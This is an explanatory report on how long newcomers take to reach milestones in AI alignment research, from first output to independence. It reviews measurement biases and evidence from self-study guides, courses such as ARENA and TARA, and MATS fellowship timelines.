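# How long newcomers take to produce useful AI alignment research

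## What the lag consists of and why it is hard to measure

AI alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems reliably act as people intend, including systems more capable than today's. The Alignment Project, an international research fund launched in 2025 with backing from the UK AI Security Institute, thinks current methods for training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for future systems. It awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The workforce is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put technical AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. Many potential newcomers are students or come from other professions, and they need time to train before they can contribute. Funders and programme organisers care how long this takes because, if very powerful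 AI is only a few years away, people who train slowly could be ready too late to matter.

The lag is the calendar time from recruitment to a stated milestone. Recruitment is the point at which a person decides to work on alignment and starts preparing or applying. Much of the disagreement about the lag's length comes from people not saying which milestone they mean.

### Four milestones

The earliest milestone is first output, the first public piece of alignment research of any kind, whether a forum post, code, a preprint or a paper. The second is the first paper, either an unreviewed preprint or a peer-reviewed paper accepted by a workshop, conference or journal. The third is the first full-time research job. The last is usually independence, the ability to choose good research questions and lead projects without close supervision.

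Lena, an invented software engineer, decides in month 0 to work on alignment. She studies for six months, and in month 4 she posts a small replication of a published experiment on a forum. The same month she applies for a fellowship, a full-time mentored research placement of a few months. She is rejected, but a later application succeeds and she starts in month 15. She finishes her experiments in month 20 and puts a preprint online in month 22, and a workshop accepts the paper in month 26. She gets a research job in month 30. Around month 60 her employer lets her pick a question and run the project herself.

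Lena reached her first output after four months, a first preprint after 22 months, a peer-reviewed paper after 26, a job after two and a half years and independence after five years. Any of these times could truthfully be called her lag, so a course organiser could advertise four months and a sceptic could cite five years.

Careers do not always follow this order. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles on empirical research straight away, even without a background in machine learning. They may therefore hold a job long before they publish anything. The guide also treats admission to a top-ten machine learning PhD as a path towards leading research, a different milestone that takes a different amount of time to reach.

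The choice of starting point also makes the lag hard to measure. If a physicist turns to alignment after finishing a doctorate, the lag excludes the doctorate, though the doctorate probably shortens it. If someone does a machine learning PhD in order to work on alignment, the lag includes the whole PhD, even though the two people may have spent equally long in education.

### The parts of the lag

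Lena's first thirty months include most of the parts of any newcomer's lag: learning the basics, waiting for admission to a programme, doing a first project, writing it up and finding a job. Another part is developing judgement about which questions and experiments are worth doing, which researchers often call research taste. This happens during all the other parts and continues well after them.

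Few people have published a breakdown of their own time. *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, gives one for getting a first AI security paper into a workshop. The process took about eight months: two weeks to check that the idea was feasible, four months to build, evaluate and collect results, and another four to write the paper, including some strategic mistakes. The eight months run from the start of that project, so they are shorter than the lag from recruitment. The post also describes an earlier period when the researcher dropped projects whenever they became difficult and produced nothing substantial.

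Waiting for admission can make up much of the lag for people who want a place on a selective programme. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), the largest AI safety research fellowship, reports in *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* that 569 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, about 26%, had applied before.

Job searches add months to the lag. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 interview study of experienced professionals trying to enter the field, describes an eight-stage hiring process that lasted eight months. The job was in management, so the process may not be typical of research hiring, but other interviewees also described hiring cycles of several months.

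Some of these parts can overlap. A newcomer can study while waiting for a decision, look for a job while the paper is under review, and draft the methods section while experiments run. Lena's parts add up to 32 months before her job (six of study, eleven of waiting, five of experiments, two of writing and eight of job search), but she spent two months both studying and waiting, so only 30 months passed. Other parts have to come in sequence. Researchers need results before they can write them up, and a selective programme or employer will often want to see some earlier work.

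Because of this overlap, a programme can speed up learning a good deal without shortening the lag. If a better course had taught Lena the basics in three months instead of six, her fellowship would still have begun in month 15 and every later milestone would have stayed where it was, unless the extra knowledge had got her a place at the first attempt.

### Leong's nineteen years

A much-discussed illustration of the lag is a thought experiment, not based on measurements. In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Chris Leong (2022) imagined a new local AI safety group to ask how long an outreach project needs to reach its full effect. The founder takes two years to develop a solid set of programmes and two more to scale them up. The group then runs for five years. Its members take five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing effective research.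 The total is nineteen years, and Leong added that it would be longer if people tended to become effective only after ten years.

Of those five numbers, only the five years a member takes to become a capable researcher are a lag in the sense used here. The first four years are spent building the organisation, and a newcomer who joins an existing group skips them. Recruits arrive during the five years the group runs, and the last five years are the useful work they go on to do. So nineteen years is the time until the final recruits have finished that work, and the first results come much sooner. By Leong's numbers, a person who joins when the scaled-up group opens in year 4 is capable in year 9, and anyone who joined the founder's early, clumsy activities could be capable by about year 5.

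A commenter named Justis questioned the estimate, asking whether the leading safety researchers had really spent several years in the field before producing anything useful. Justis's impression was that many had been strong "almost right away", or after a year or so, but said this might be wrong. Thomas Woodside more or less took the long lag for granted and drew a harsher conclusion from it. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can) were five years away, Woodside expected recruiting undergraduates "to not matter at all", though outreach to executives, policymakers and established machine learning researchers would have a different timeline. Leong later added a note saying it was plausible that the critical period for recruitment had already passed.

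Neither Leong nor the commenters offered data. Judging by their wording, I think they were also talking about different people. Leong meant how long ordinary members of a local group take to become capable researchers, whereas Justis meant how long the most successful people in the field took to first produce anything useful, so the estimates of five years and one year could both be right.

Nearly four years later, Asya Bergal (2026) sided with the short estimate in the comments on her post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She put the time between people "getting engaged and doing useful work" at under a year in many cases, even for some university students. Bergal worked at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Grantmakers see many careers, so her impression deserves more weight than an outsider's. But she didn't say what proportion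 "many cases" represents, and the careers in her post vary widely. Adam Kaufman went from a student reading group to a MATS fellowship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and took time off his degree to stay on there. Marius Hobbhahn received a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI in his first week at university in 2015, took a master's and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and started safety research on the side in 2022. He founded the evaluation company Apollo Research after MATS in 2023.

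Bergal calls these examples partly cherry-picked. She also chose only people who had begun safety-relevant work within the last five years and were already doing work she considered impactful. These criteria exclude anyone who needed more than five years of such work to reach that point, which limits what the examples can show about speed.

### Censoring, survivorship and selection

Later sections review data that are better than anecdotes. Nearly all of these data are susceptible to at least one of three distortions, which usually make the lag look shorter than it is.

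Censoring occurs when people are observed before they have had time to reach the milestone. Suppose five people start together and will take 4, 8, 12, 18 and 30 months to publish a first paper, an average of 14.4 months. A researcher who checks at month 10 will find two papers with an average lag of 6 months, and at month 20 will find four with an average of 10.5 months. The average rises only because the slower people have begun to appear in the data.

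Academic careers show the same pattern. *Obtaining a PhD in Portugal* followed doctoral scholarship holders up to July 2022 and found that the average time to the degree fell from 5.54 years for those who started in 1995–1997 to 4.67 years for those who started in 2012. Part of that fall may be real. But the average covers only people who had finished, and the 2012 group had the lowest completion rate, 81.2%, with some of its members possibly still writing. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* found an average of 6.7 years for the step up to full professor and called this figure "suspiciously brief", because the follow-up ended in 2020, well before many of the professors would have been promoted.

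This problem is severe in alignment data because the programmes are young. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a 2026 analysis of its own records, 26 of 42 fellows in cohort 6.0 (62%) had at least one publication, against 12 of 87 (14%) in cohort 9.0. These rates are not directly comparable because, as MATS points out, the older fellows had had about two years to publish and the newer ones about six months.

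The standard remedy is survival analysis, which includes people who haven't yet published for as long as they were observed. Suppose ten people are watched for 24 months and ten newer ones for only six. In each group two people publish within six months, and in the older group four more publish by month 24. A plain count gives 8 published out of 20, or 40%. Survival analysis instead calculates the share who remain unpublished in each interval and multiplies the shares. Over the first six months, 16 of 20 people remain unpublished, or 0.8. Over the next eighteen months, only the eight unpublished people in the older group are still under observation, and four of them remain unpublished, or 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 still unpublished at month 24, so an estimated 60% publish within two years. This estimate holds only if the newer recruits resemble the older ones. *Quantifying Attrition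 in Science* (2024) used this approach to study how long scientists stay in research. It followed everyone who first published in 2000 year by year and treated those whose latest paper dated from 2019 or after as censored, meaning that they had not yet been observed to leave.

Survivorship bias is a separate problem, which arises when researchers survey only the people who stayed, and longer follow-up does not fix it. Suppose ten newcomers start and four publish after 12 months. The other six would each need 36 months, but four give up after two years. A survey of working researchers in year four would include only the six who published, and their median lag is 12 months. Among all ten, it took 36 months for at least half to publish, and four never did.

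Some newcomers give up on research. The post on the leaky pipeline mentions roughly a dozen friends who had taken courses from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety online. Very few had gone on to publish peer-reviewed technical work, and those who abandoned research blamed a lack of mentorship and guidance. Bergal cites Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of 329 people as evidence that recruitment programmes work. But the survey sampled people who were already working on catastrophic risks or were likely to, so it would largely have missed those who gave up.

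Low response rates cause a similar problem. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 people responded, 46% of those eligible, and 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme. That is about 49 people out of roughly 157 alumni. If none of the non-respondents had published, the true share would be 31%; if all of them had, it would be 85%. The true share is perhaps below 68%, since people with good news are more inclined to fill in a form about their career.

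Selection can make a programme seem to shorten the lag when it has only admitted people who were already close to the milestone. For example, if 20 of 100 applicants have research experience and need six more months to write a paper, while the other 80 are beginners who need 24, the average over all applicants is 20.4 months. A programme that admits nine of the experienced applicants and one beginner will report an average of 7.8 months, even if it teaches them nothing.

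MATS is selective enough for this to matter. It made about 120 offers to those 2,200 applicants, around one in eighteen. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, MATS found that applicants' earlier publication records contributed most to predicting whether they would publish afterwards. In the 2024 survey, 20% of responding alumni held a PhD and another 40% held a master's degree. Selection also tends to make the measured lag start later. Lena's preprint appeared 22 months after she decided to work on alignment, but a programme's records will normally cover only the seven months from the start of her fellowship.

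### Publication as a sign of useful work

Even without these distortions, the measured lag would usually end at a publication, because outsiders can count publications more easily than they can recognise useful research. In the MATS survey, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much alignment work first appears. Some posts there are excellent, but none needs a reviewer's approval. The independent researcher with the workshop paper does not accept forum posts or preprints as proof that a newcomer has become productive, and instead requires peer review, because it means experts have judged the contribution valuable. Peer review is also an unreliable signal, since its outcomes can be hard to predict. The same researcher had given the accepted paper a 70% chance of rejection, and an earlier economics paper, which a journal rejected, a 65% chance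 of acceptance.

Early work may benefit its author more than the field. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that his first safety internship, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was "kind of useless impact wise". He said the next, at DeepMind, was not particularly impactful either, though it taught him real skills and convinced him that the career existed. Nanda's lag was short if measured to his first output, but at least a year longer if measured to the first work he thinks mattered.

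Counting publications can also understate what newcomers contribute. An engineer who builds tools for a safety team may never appear on a paper, and a publication count would not include founding Apollo Research. MATS calls publication a "narrow outcome" for this reason. Automated matching adds more errors. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, warns that "no publication observed by the cutoff" covers papers that never came out, papers that have not come out yet and papers that the matching software failed to find.

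Using citations to judge which papers are useful brings back the problem of censoring. Fellows in MATS cohort 5.0 averaged 41.7 citations and those in cohort 9.0 averaged 2.2, mostly because the earlier cohort's papers had been out longer. *Bias at the Borderline* counts citations over the three years after publication. By that standard, nobody could judge before 2028 whether a newcomer's first paper from 2025 was useful.

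## Self-study, courses and part-time projects

A newcomer can start studying alone immediately, without applying for anything. Short courses add teachers and classmates, and part-time projects usually add a mentor. Few people have measured how long newcomers on these routes take to produce research. The published material is mostly advice, end-of-course surveys, and a few counts of who was working in the field a year or more later.

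### Nanda's schedule for interpretability

In 2025, Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda published a detailed timetable for learning mechanistic interpretability. This branch of safety research tries to understand an AI model by studying its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes as it runs).

The first stage lasts at most a month, by which Nanda means about 200 working hours. He assumes that the learner already knows basic Python and some machine learning. The learner studies linear algebra, writes a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch, and practises a handful of core techniques. One of these, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts affect the answer. After this stage the learner should be able to explain each technique correctly to a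 friend and apply it to a small, old model such as GPT-2 Small, looking things up where necessary. Nanda tells people to move on after a month even if they don't feel finished. He says academic types often make the mistake of spending months reading papers before writing any code.

The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Nanda suggests, for example, replicating the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, then trying the method on a different model. After each project, the learner spends at least an hour reviewing what went wrong. By the end of this stage, the learner should be able to run a small experiment, get unstuck when it fails and try seriously to disprove a hunch. Nanda treats a public write-up as a bonus at this stage.

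In the third stage the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks, and drops the project after each sprint unless it is going very well. Nanda wants people to start choosing their own questions at this stage and to write up the sprints that worked as a blog post, preprint or workshop paper, so first output normally comes here. The times for the stages add up to roughly seven to ten weeks of full-time work by the end of the first sprint, not counting the write-up. But Nanda expects projects to fail often and sets no limit on the number of sprints. People with jobs will take much longer. Someone who can spare ten hours a week would need 20 weeks for the first stage alone.

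Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly a learner finds out whether they got something right. Feedback comes within minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, and within days for exploring a problem without getting stuck. It takes weeks for choosing the next experiment or deciding when to abandon a project, and months for coming up with good research ideas, which Nanda considers the core of research taste. A learner who runs ten small experiments a day gets about 200 rounds of feedback in a working month, but in that time might find out whether one project idea was any good.

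Nanda advises beginners to avoid relying on the slow-to-learn skills at first, by extending a published paper or taking a question from a mentor. This helps them produce their first output sooner but does little to make them independent. He also warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one.

These times are a mentor's estimates, not measurements. Nanda has supervised many newcomers, but he doesn't say how many people have followed the schedule or how long each stage took them. Those he knows best had already won a place with him through MATS, so they probably learn faster than most people who find the guide online. He also considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. Other branches of alignment could well take longer.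 The schedule also prepares people only for independent research. Most industry labs expect much stronger engineering, which Nanda says takes much longer to learn.

Some people lose time before they begin the first stage. One recent graduate asked Nanda whether choosing a research area should take hours, days or weeks. Nanda recommended trying the basics, perhaps with a small project over a weekend, and described people who spend all their time looking for the optimal thing to do and never do anything. A reader admitted to the same habit of following links until a new article recommended a different plan.

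### Career advice and career histories

80,000 Hours gives a much wider range in its career review. It says exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, but others may need several years to build the skills to apply. These estimates are for reaching a research role, which for most people comes later than the first write-up in Nanda's schedule.

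The review also describes two tests that employers have used. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Three hundred hours is seven and a half weeks of full-time work, or 30 weeks at ten hours a week. Both figures describe how fast capable candidates work and exclude the months or years they took to become capable. Both tests date from before AI models could do much of this work.

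80,000 Hours says that many of the people it talks to try learning on their own. It thinks this is fairly tough for many of them because they have much less structure and mentorship.

Real careers fit this picture fairly well. *How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022) profiles eleven people, based on interviews. John Wentworth became interested in the nature of agency during five years as a data scientist. He quit his job in 2018, attended a summer fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, and won a grant that autumn to do alignment research. Alex Turner read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, during a PhD on another topic. Turner then worked through a lot of mathematics from MIRI's reading guide, got to know safety researchers, and was an intern at a Berkeley alignment centre by 2018.

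Others took longer. William Saunders read about the subject as an undergraduate, took a master's degree and spent a year and a half at Google improving his machine learning skills before he did any safety work. Ramana Kumar was reading LessWrong in 2008, when it was getting started. He did a PhD in computer science and took part in a MIRI workshop and a grant-funded collaboration before he joined DeepMind's safety team.

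Even the people in this group who produced research quickly had prepared for a long time. Wentworth took less than a year, counting from his resignation, but he had already been thinking about related questions for years. Few of the eleven relied on self-study alone. Three had dropped out of PhDs, almost all the others had finished one or were still doing one, and many had joined a programme for early-career researchers. The histories rarely include the date of someone's first research, so they can't be used to calculate the lag to first output.

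*How to become an AI safety researcher* warns that the eleven are not a random sample and that survivorship bias matters. The sample may also lean towards slow routes. A commenter who checked staff backgrounds at other safety organisations found that only one of eight researchers at Redwood Research and five of eleven at MIRI had ever started a PhD.

### ARENA and TARA

Courses record who starts, so they can at least count who finishes. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time, five-week bootcamp in London. The first week, on neural networks, is optional. Participants program in pairs and spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). In the last week they do a small project and get career advice.

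The table gives results from ARENA's own surveys for the last three rounds. The final column is participants' average estimate of how long they would have needed to learn the material without the course.

| Round | Applications | Finished | Confirmed safety jobs at the end | Still in hiring processes | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 10.8 |
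| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 9.4 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 9.6 |

The job figures are weak evidence of the course's effect. All six people with confirmed jobs in the latest round had their offers before that round began, and the four in the 2025 round included people who were continuing in safety work. ARENA traces two of the six latest hiring processes to participants' time in London. Another 13 of the 26 were applying for safety roles or planning to. The survey was taken on the final day, so it doesn't show how those applications turned out, and it is far too early to look for papers.

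ARENA's participants are not typical beginners. In the latest round, eight of the 26 came from safety work or fellowships, and twelve held a doctorate or were working towards one. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. An average newcomer would probably need longer than its participants' 9.6 weeks.

By that estimate, ARENA teaches its material more than twice as fast as people could learn it alone, since it covers 9.6 weeks of self-study in four weeks. But the comparison leaves out the wait between the application deadline and the start of the course. Applications for the latest round closed on 8 March and the course began on 25 May, eleven weeks later. The two earlier rounds had gaps of ten and eleven weeks. A disciplined person who started studying full time on 8 March and took 9.6 weeks would have covered the taught material before the course opened, whereas participants finished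 almost 16 weeks after the deadline.

Most people are probably not that disciplined. One participant told ARENA the main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen", more than speed. Another seriously doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. If that is common, the course shortens the lag mainly by helping people finish the curriculum.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), an Australian programme, teaches part of ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays, for people who can't leave their job, studies or family for weeks at a time. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. TARA picked 21 people from 46 applicants without interviewing them, and 19 finished. Those 19 estimated their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum independently at 41.8% on average, and nine put it at 30% or lower.

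About 90% of the people who started TARA finished it, while, judging by the finishers' own estimates, fewer than half of them would have got through the curriculum alone. The true gap could be smaller. People who have just enjoyed a course may underrate what they would have done without it. The question also covered all of ARENA's material, while TARA left out reinforcement learning. TARA took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and paid back 165 to those who completed the course, which may have kept a few people going. But the two people who dropped out didn't answer the final survey and might have rated their chances even lower.

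Part-time study takes much longer in calendar time. TARA's participants met on fourteen Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00, a total of 105 hours including breaks, and studied at home for about three and a half hours a week outside the project weeks. That makes roughly 140 hours in three months, less than Nanda allows for the basics alone. TARA calculated that covering the whole ARENA curriculum at this pace would have taken 25 weeks.

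Participants spent the last three weeks on projects, which TARA encouraged them to publish as a blog post or code. They could therefore produce a first output within about three months of starting, though TARA's report doesn't give the number who published. By the time the report came out, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme, three had part-time safety roles thanks to their projects, and one was turning a project into a paper.

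According to a later count by TARA (2026), nine of the 15 graduates from 2025 it could track (60%) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. Since 19 people finished, the true share is between 47% and 68%, depending on what happened to the other four. That is a good result for a course that cost about 900 Australian dollars per person. But many people do their first serious research during a fellowship, so some of the nine may still have been a long way from a first paper.

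### Two longer follow-ups

BlueDot, an online course provider, offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024, BlueDot surveyed the alumni and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of safety work. It concluded that 123 of the 342, or 36%, were working on AI safety more or less full time.

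If all of the original 18 were still in the field, 105 of the other 324 people, nearly a third, had moved into it within about two years. That is much more encouraging than the experience of the independent researcher whose friends took BlueDot courses and mostly never published peer-reviewed work. The two can easily both be right, because BlueDot counted jobs, which need not involve research, and the researcher counted papers.

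Not all 105 can be attributed to the course. By BlueDot's count, 85 of them said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety, and many would presumably have done so anyway. BlueDot argues that the course helped them find good roles sooner, but it relies on their survey answers for this and doesn't say how much sooner. The other 20, about 6% of everyone offered a place, had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

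Even that number depends on judgement. BlueDot compared people's earlier plans with what they later did and said, and had no control group of similar people who didn't take the course. The 108 applicants who got no offer would have been an imperfect but useful one. Staff also knew little in 2022 about who was attending or doing the reading, so the 123 may include people who hardly took part. The field was also growing quickly and creating jobs for people who had never taken a course.

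AI Safety Camp puts newcomers in small teams under a research lead. Each team works on a project for some weeks and writes up what it finds. The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to study its effects. Arb disclosed that its directors had attended the camp, though the analyst who led the study was not one of them.

Arb looked up the publication records of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online, and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. After removing people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Arb was left with eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. A survey gave a less certain answer, because only 24 of the 249 participants in the surveyed group responded. Four respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, but the share would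 be under 2% of the whole group if no one else felt the same. Arb estimated, with 70% confidence, that between 5% and 10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so.

Of the same 101 people, 67 had some written work on AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 had a publication of some kind. The number falls to 21 when limited to people who were new to publishing in the area. Arb also excluded the camp projects and any work that followed from them, because it wanted to know who had gone on to a research career. A measure of time to first output would include a write-up of the camp project, which could appear within months of joining.

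Arb's results don't show how long participants took to publish, because Arb recorded only whether they published after the camp. Some of the 80 people outside the group of 21 may also have published since.

A comment on the study describes a participant who combined these routes. This person had just left a job and spent four months learning and working hard on a camp project while taking the alignment course. They then got a place at MATS, and afterwards did about a year of independent research on a grant. Each programme could reasonably count this person as a success, so adding up the programmes' results would count the same career several times.

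### Grants for studying alone

Some funders pay people to study independently. Arb examined the records of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, and found that grants involving independent study paid an average of $53,000 a year. To compare their cost with that of the camp, Arb generously assumed that every grant produced a safety researcher who would not otherwise have become one. No study of what the grantees went on to do seems to exist, and the lag for people who rely on self-study alone is unmeasured.

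The people who give up are especially hard to find. Suppose 100 people start working through ARENA's online exercises at home. Ten publish something after a year, and the other 90 stop within a few weeks. The ten will turn up on forums, in fellowship applications and perhaps in interviews about how they got into the field. The 90 never filled in a form, so nobody knows to ask what happened to them. An outsider sees ten people who took a year to publish and can't tell whether 12 people started or 1,000.

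To fix this, someone would need to keep a record of people when they start. BlueDot could trace its students two years later because it had their application forms. Funders could do the same with their grantees, although these are already a selected group. ARENA intends to add user accounts and progress trackers to the website that hosts its exercises. If it does, it could find out how many people begin the curriculum alone, where they stop and how long the rest take to finish.

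## Full-time research fellowships, from application to first result

Fellowships usually advertise nine to thirteen weeks of research, or about four months at the longer ones. Going from application to a finished paper takes much longer, because applicants wait months to start and many fellows need extra time to finish. Peer review then adds several months.

### One fellow's calendar

Omar, a hypothetical physicist, applies for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS. Applications were open from 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026, and the form takes most people an hour or two (MATS, 2026). From late January through March, applicants who passed the first stage went through reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentors they wanted. Offers went out between mid-March and early April. Omar gets one and starts in early June, about four and a half months after the application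 deadline.

The main programme lasts 12 weeks. Omar settles on a project in the first week or two, hands in a research plan about halfway through and presents a poster in late August. By then he has promising results but no finished paper, so he applies for the extension phase. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the extension typically begins about two weeks after the main programme and lasts 6 to 12 months. Omar stays for six months and puts a preprint online in mid-March 2027.

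Omar also wants a peer-reviewed paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The submission deadline in 2024 was 22 May, and in 2025 the University of Central Florida was announcing its accepted papers by 23 September (UCF, 2025). If the 2027 conference keeps a similar schedule, he will submit in May and hear back in September.

| Milestone | Date | Months since the application deadline |
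|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 18 January 2026 | 0 |
| Offer | mid-March to early April 2026 | 2 to 2½ |
| Start of research | early June 2026 | 4½ |
| Poster, end of main programme | late August 2026 | 7 |
| Start of extension | mid-September 2026 | 8 |
| Preprint, end of extension | mid-March 2027 | 14 |
| Submission to NeurIPS | May 2027 | 16 |
| Decision | September 2027 | 20 |

Omar does research for about nine of the 20 months. He spends four and a half months waiting to start, and another six waiting for the conference deadline and then for the reviewers. Measured from recruitment, his lag is longer than 20 months, because he had to prepare before he applied. MATS's ideal applicant has done technical research before, generally at postgraduate level, and knows the field about as well as someone who has finished a BlueDot course.

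A quicker fellow could put a preprint online at the end of the main programme, seven months after the deadline. A less lucky one would have to resubmit elsewhere after a rejection. ICLR, another leading conference, accepted 28% of nearly 19,000 submissions in 2026 (USC Viterbi, *USC at ICLR 2026*, 2026). Fellows' papers may do better than average because experienced researchers help write them, but a first rejection is common and usually adds several months' delay.

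Other rounds have a similar wait between the application deadline and the start. It was 16 weeks for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort and for the summer 2026 round of LASR Labs, a fellowship in London. It will be 19 weeks for MATS's winter 2027 cohort. At both fellowships, the wait is longer than the main programme. The AI company Anthropic had a shorter wait of 12 weeks for the July 2026 cohort of its fellowship.

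The wait can be much shorter in Neel Nanda's part of MATS, which has its own calendar. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on DMANET, a mailing list for mathematicians and computer scientists, applications closed on 23 December and decisions came around 12 January. About 32 people then began a five-week online trial on 2 February, less than six weeks after the deadline. Only some of them went on to the full programme, so Nanda could watch people work before making his final choice, and those he turned down still received five weeks of training.

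### The cost of rejection

Most applicants never reach Omar's second milestone. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. A language model first screened out about a tenth of the applicants for clearly falling below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining 1,991 on skills and experience, and 804 stayed in contention. Mentors invited 519 of these to a work test or interview and ranked 189 as people they might take. The 63 who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

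Competition has grown. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records 878 completed applications for cohort 7.0 and 2,210 for cohort 10.0 (summer 2026).

About a quarter of summer applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of the difference to the early stages, which returning applicants passed more often. They may have improved since their last attempt or learned how to write a better application. The weakest of those rejected earlier may also not have reapplied.

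Applicants who have spent longer in AI safety seem only slightly more likely to be ranked by mentors. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares how long ranked and unranked applicants had been involved in the field. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had been involved longer about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if involvement made no difference. Only 1,235 people gave a usable answer.

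Two-thirds of the people whom mentors ranked received an offer. If that share was the same for first-time and returning applicants, a first-time applicant had about a 4% chance of an offer and a returning applicant about 10%. Someone who applied three times at those odds would have roughly a 22% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.90). This is probably too high for a typical rejected applicant, since the people who reapply are likely to be stronger than those who give up.

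Each failed application delays a newcomer by months. With only summer and winter cohorts, someone who missed the June 2026 start at MATS would have had to wait about seven and a half months, until 19 January 2027. As part of a move to three cohorts a year, MATS started its first autumn cohort on 28 September 2026, which cut the delay after one rejection to about four months.

Applying to several programmes reduces the delay further. Applications for LASR Labs' summer fellowship closed on 30 March, while MATS was still sending out decisions, and the fellowship started on 20 July. An applicant whom MATS turned down in mid-March could have applied to LASR and started only seven weeks later than planned.

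Some of these delays have little to do with whether the applicant needs more training. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a timed coding test helped predict who was admitted but not how mentors later rated them. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, so applications might predict performance better across the whole pool. Even so, MATS has probably turned away many people near the cut-off who would have done as well as some of those it admitted.

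### What a fellowship supplies

Fellows can start experiments within days because someone else has usually found the question for them. At first, they don't need to be good at finding questions, which Nanda considers the slowest research skill to learn.

In the megastream, a large group of MATS mentors, fellows begin with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and the researcher who pitched it becomes their main mentor.

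Other mentors choose projects differently. In summer 2026, for example, fellows could join a group building cybersecurity benchmarks, where the mentors set the direction and left the tactics to the fellow. They could also join a more philosophical group on when people can justifiably trust AI, where mentor and fellows discussed possible topics and aimed to settle on one by week two. Either way, fellows save time on their first project but get less practice at choosing questions.

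The mentor also helps fellows avoid wasting time once the project is under way. An experienced researcher may see in one meeting that a fellow chose the wrong experiment, which a beginner can take weeks to find out. MATS promises at least an hour with a mentor each week, plus more frequent messages, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who tracks progress and helps with stalled projects, grant applications and deadlines.

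Limited access to compute, the processing power needed to run experiments on AI models, restricts what people can try at home. MATS gave each summer 2026 fellow a $12,000 compute budget, and for winter 2027 it offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Fellows also receive a stipend, housing and meals, so they can work full time. Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 hours, more than three times what TARA's part-time participants put in over a similar period.

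Fellows share an office and often a house, and can pass on what they have learned. MATS describes a case from 2024 where some new fellows missed out on such help because they didn't at first know the former fellow whose research they were extending. An early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

Fellows receive all of this help at once, so their results can't show how much time each part saves.

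### The MATS extension of 2024

For many fellows the main programme is too short to finish a paper. The best evidence comes from MATS's review of the extension phase that ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, after a ten-week main programme. Fifty fellows, then called scholars, applied and MATS accepted 36. Acceptance required a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding. Sixteen fellows worked in London, four in Berkeley and 16 remotely.

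Almost all the fellows who applied for an extension wanted to continue research they had only just started. After ten weeks, they generally felt far from having publishable results. Many said the extension is often the only time fellows produce work that outsiders can readily judge. These views come only from applicants, and a fellow who had finished a paper in ten weeks might have had less reason to apply.

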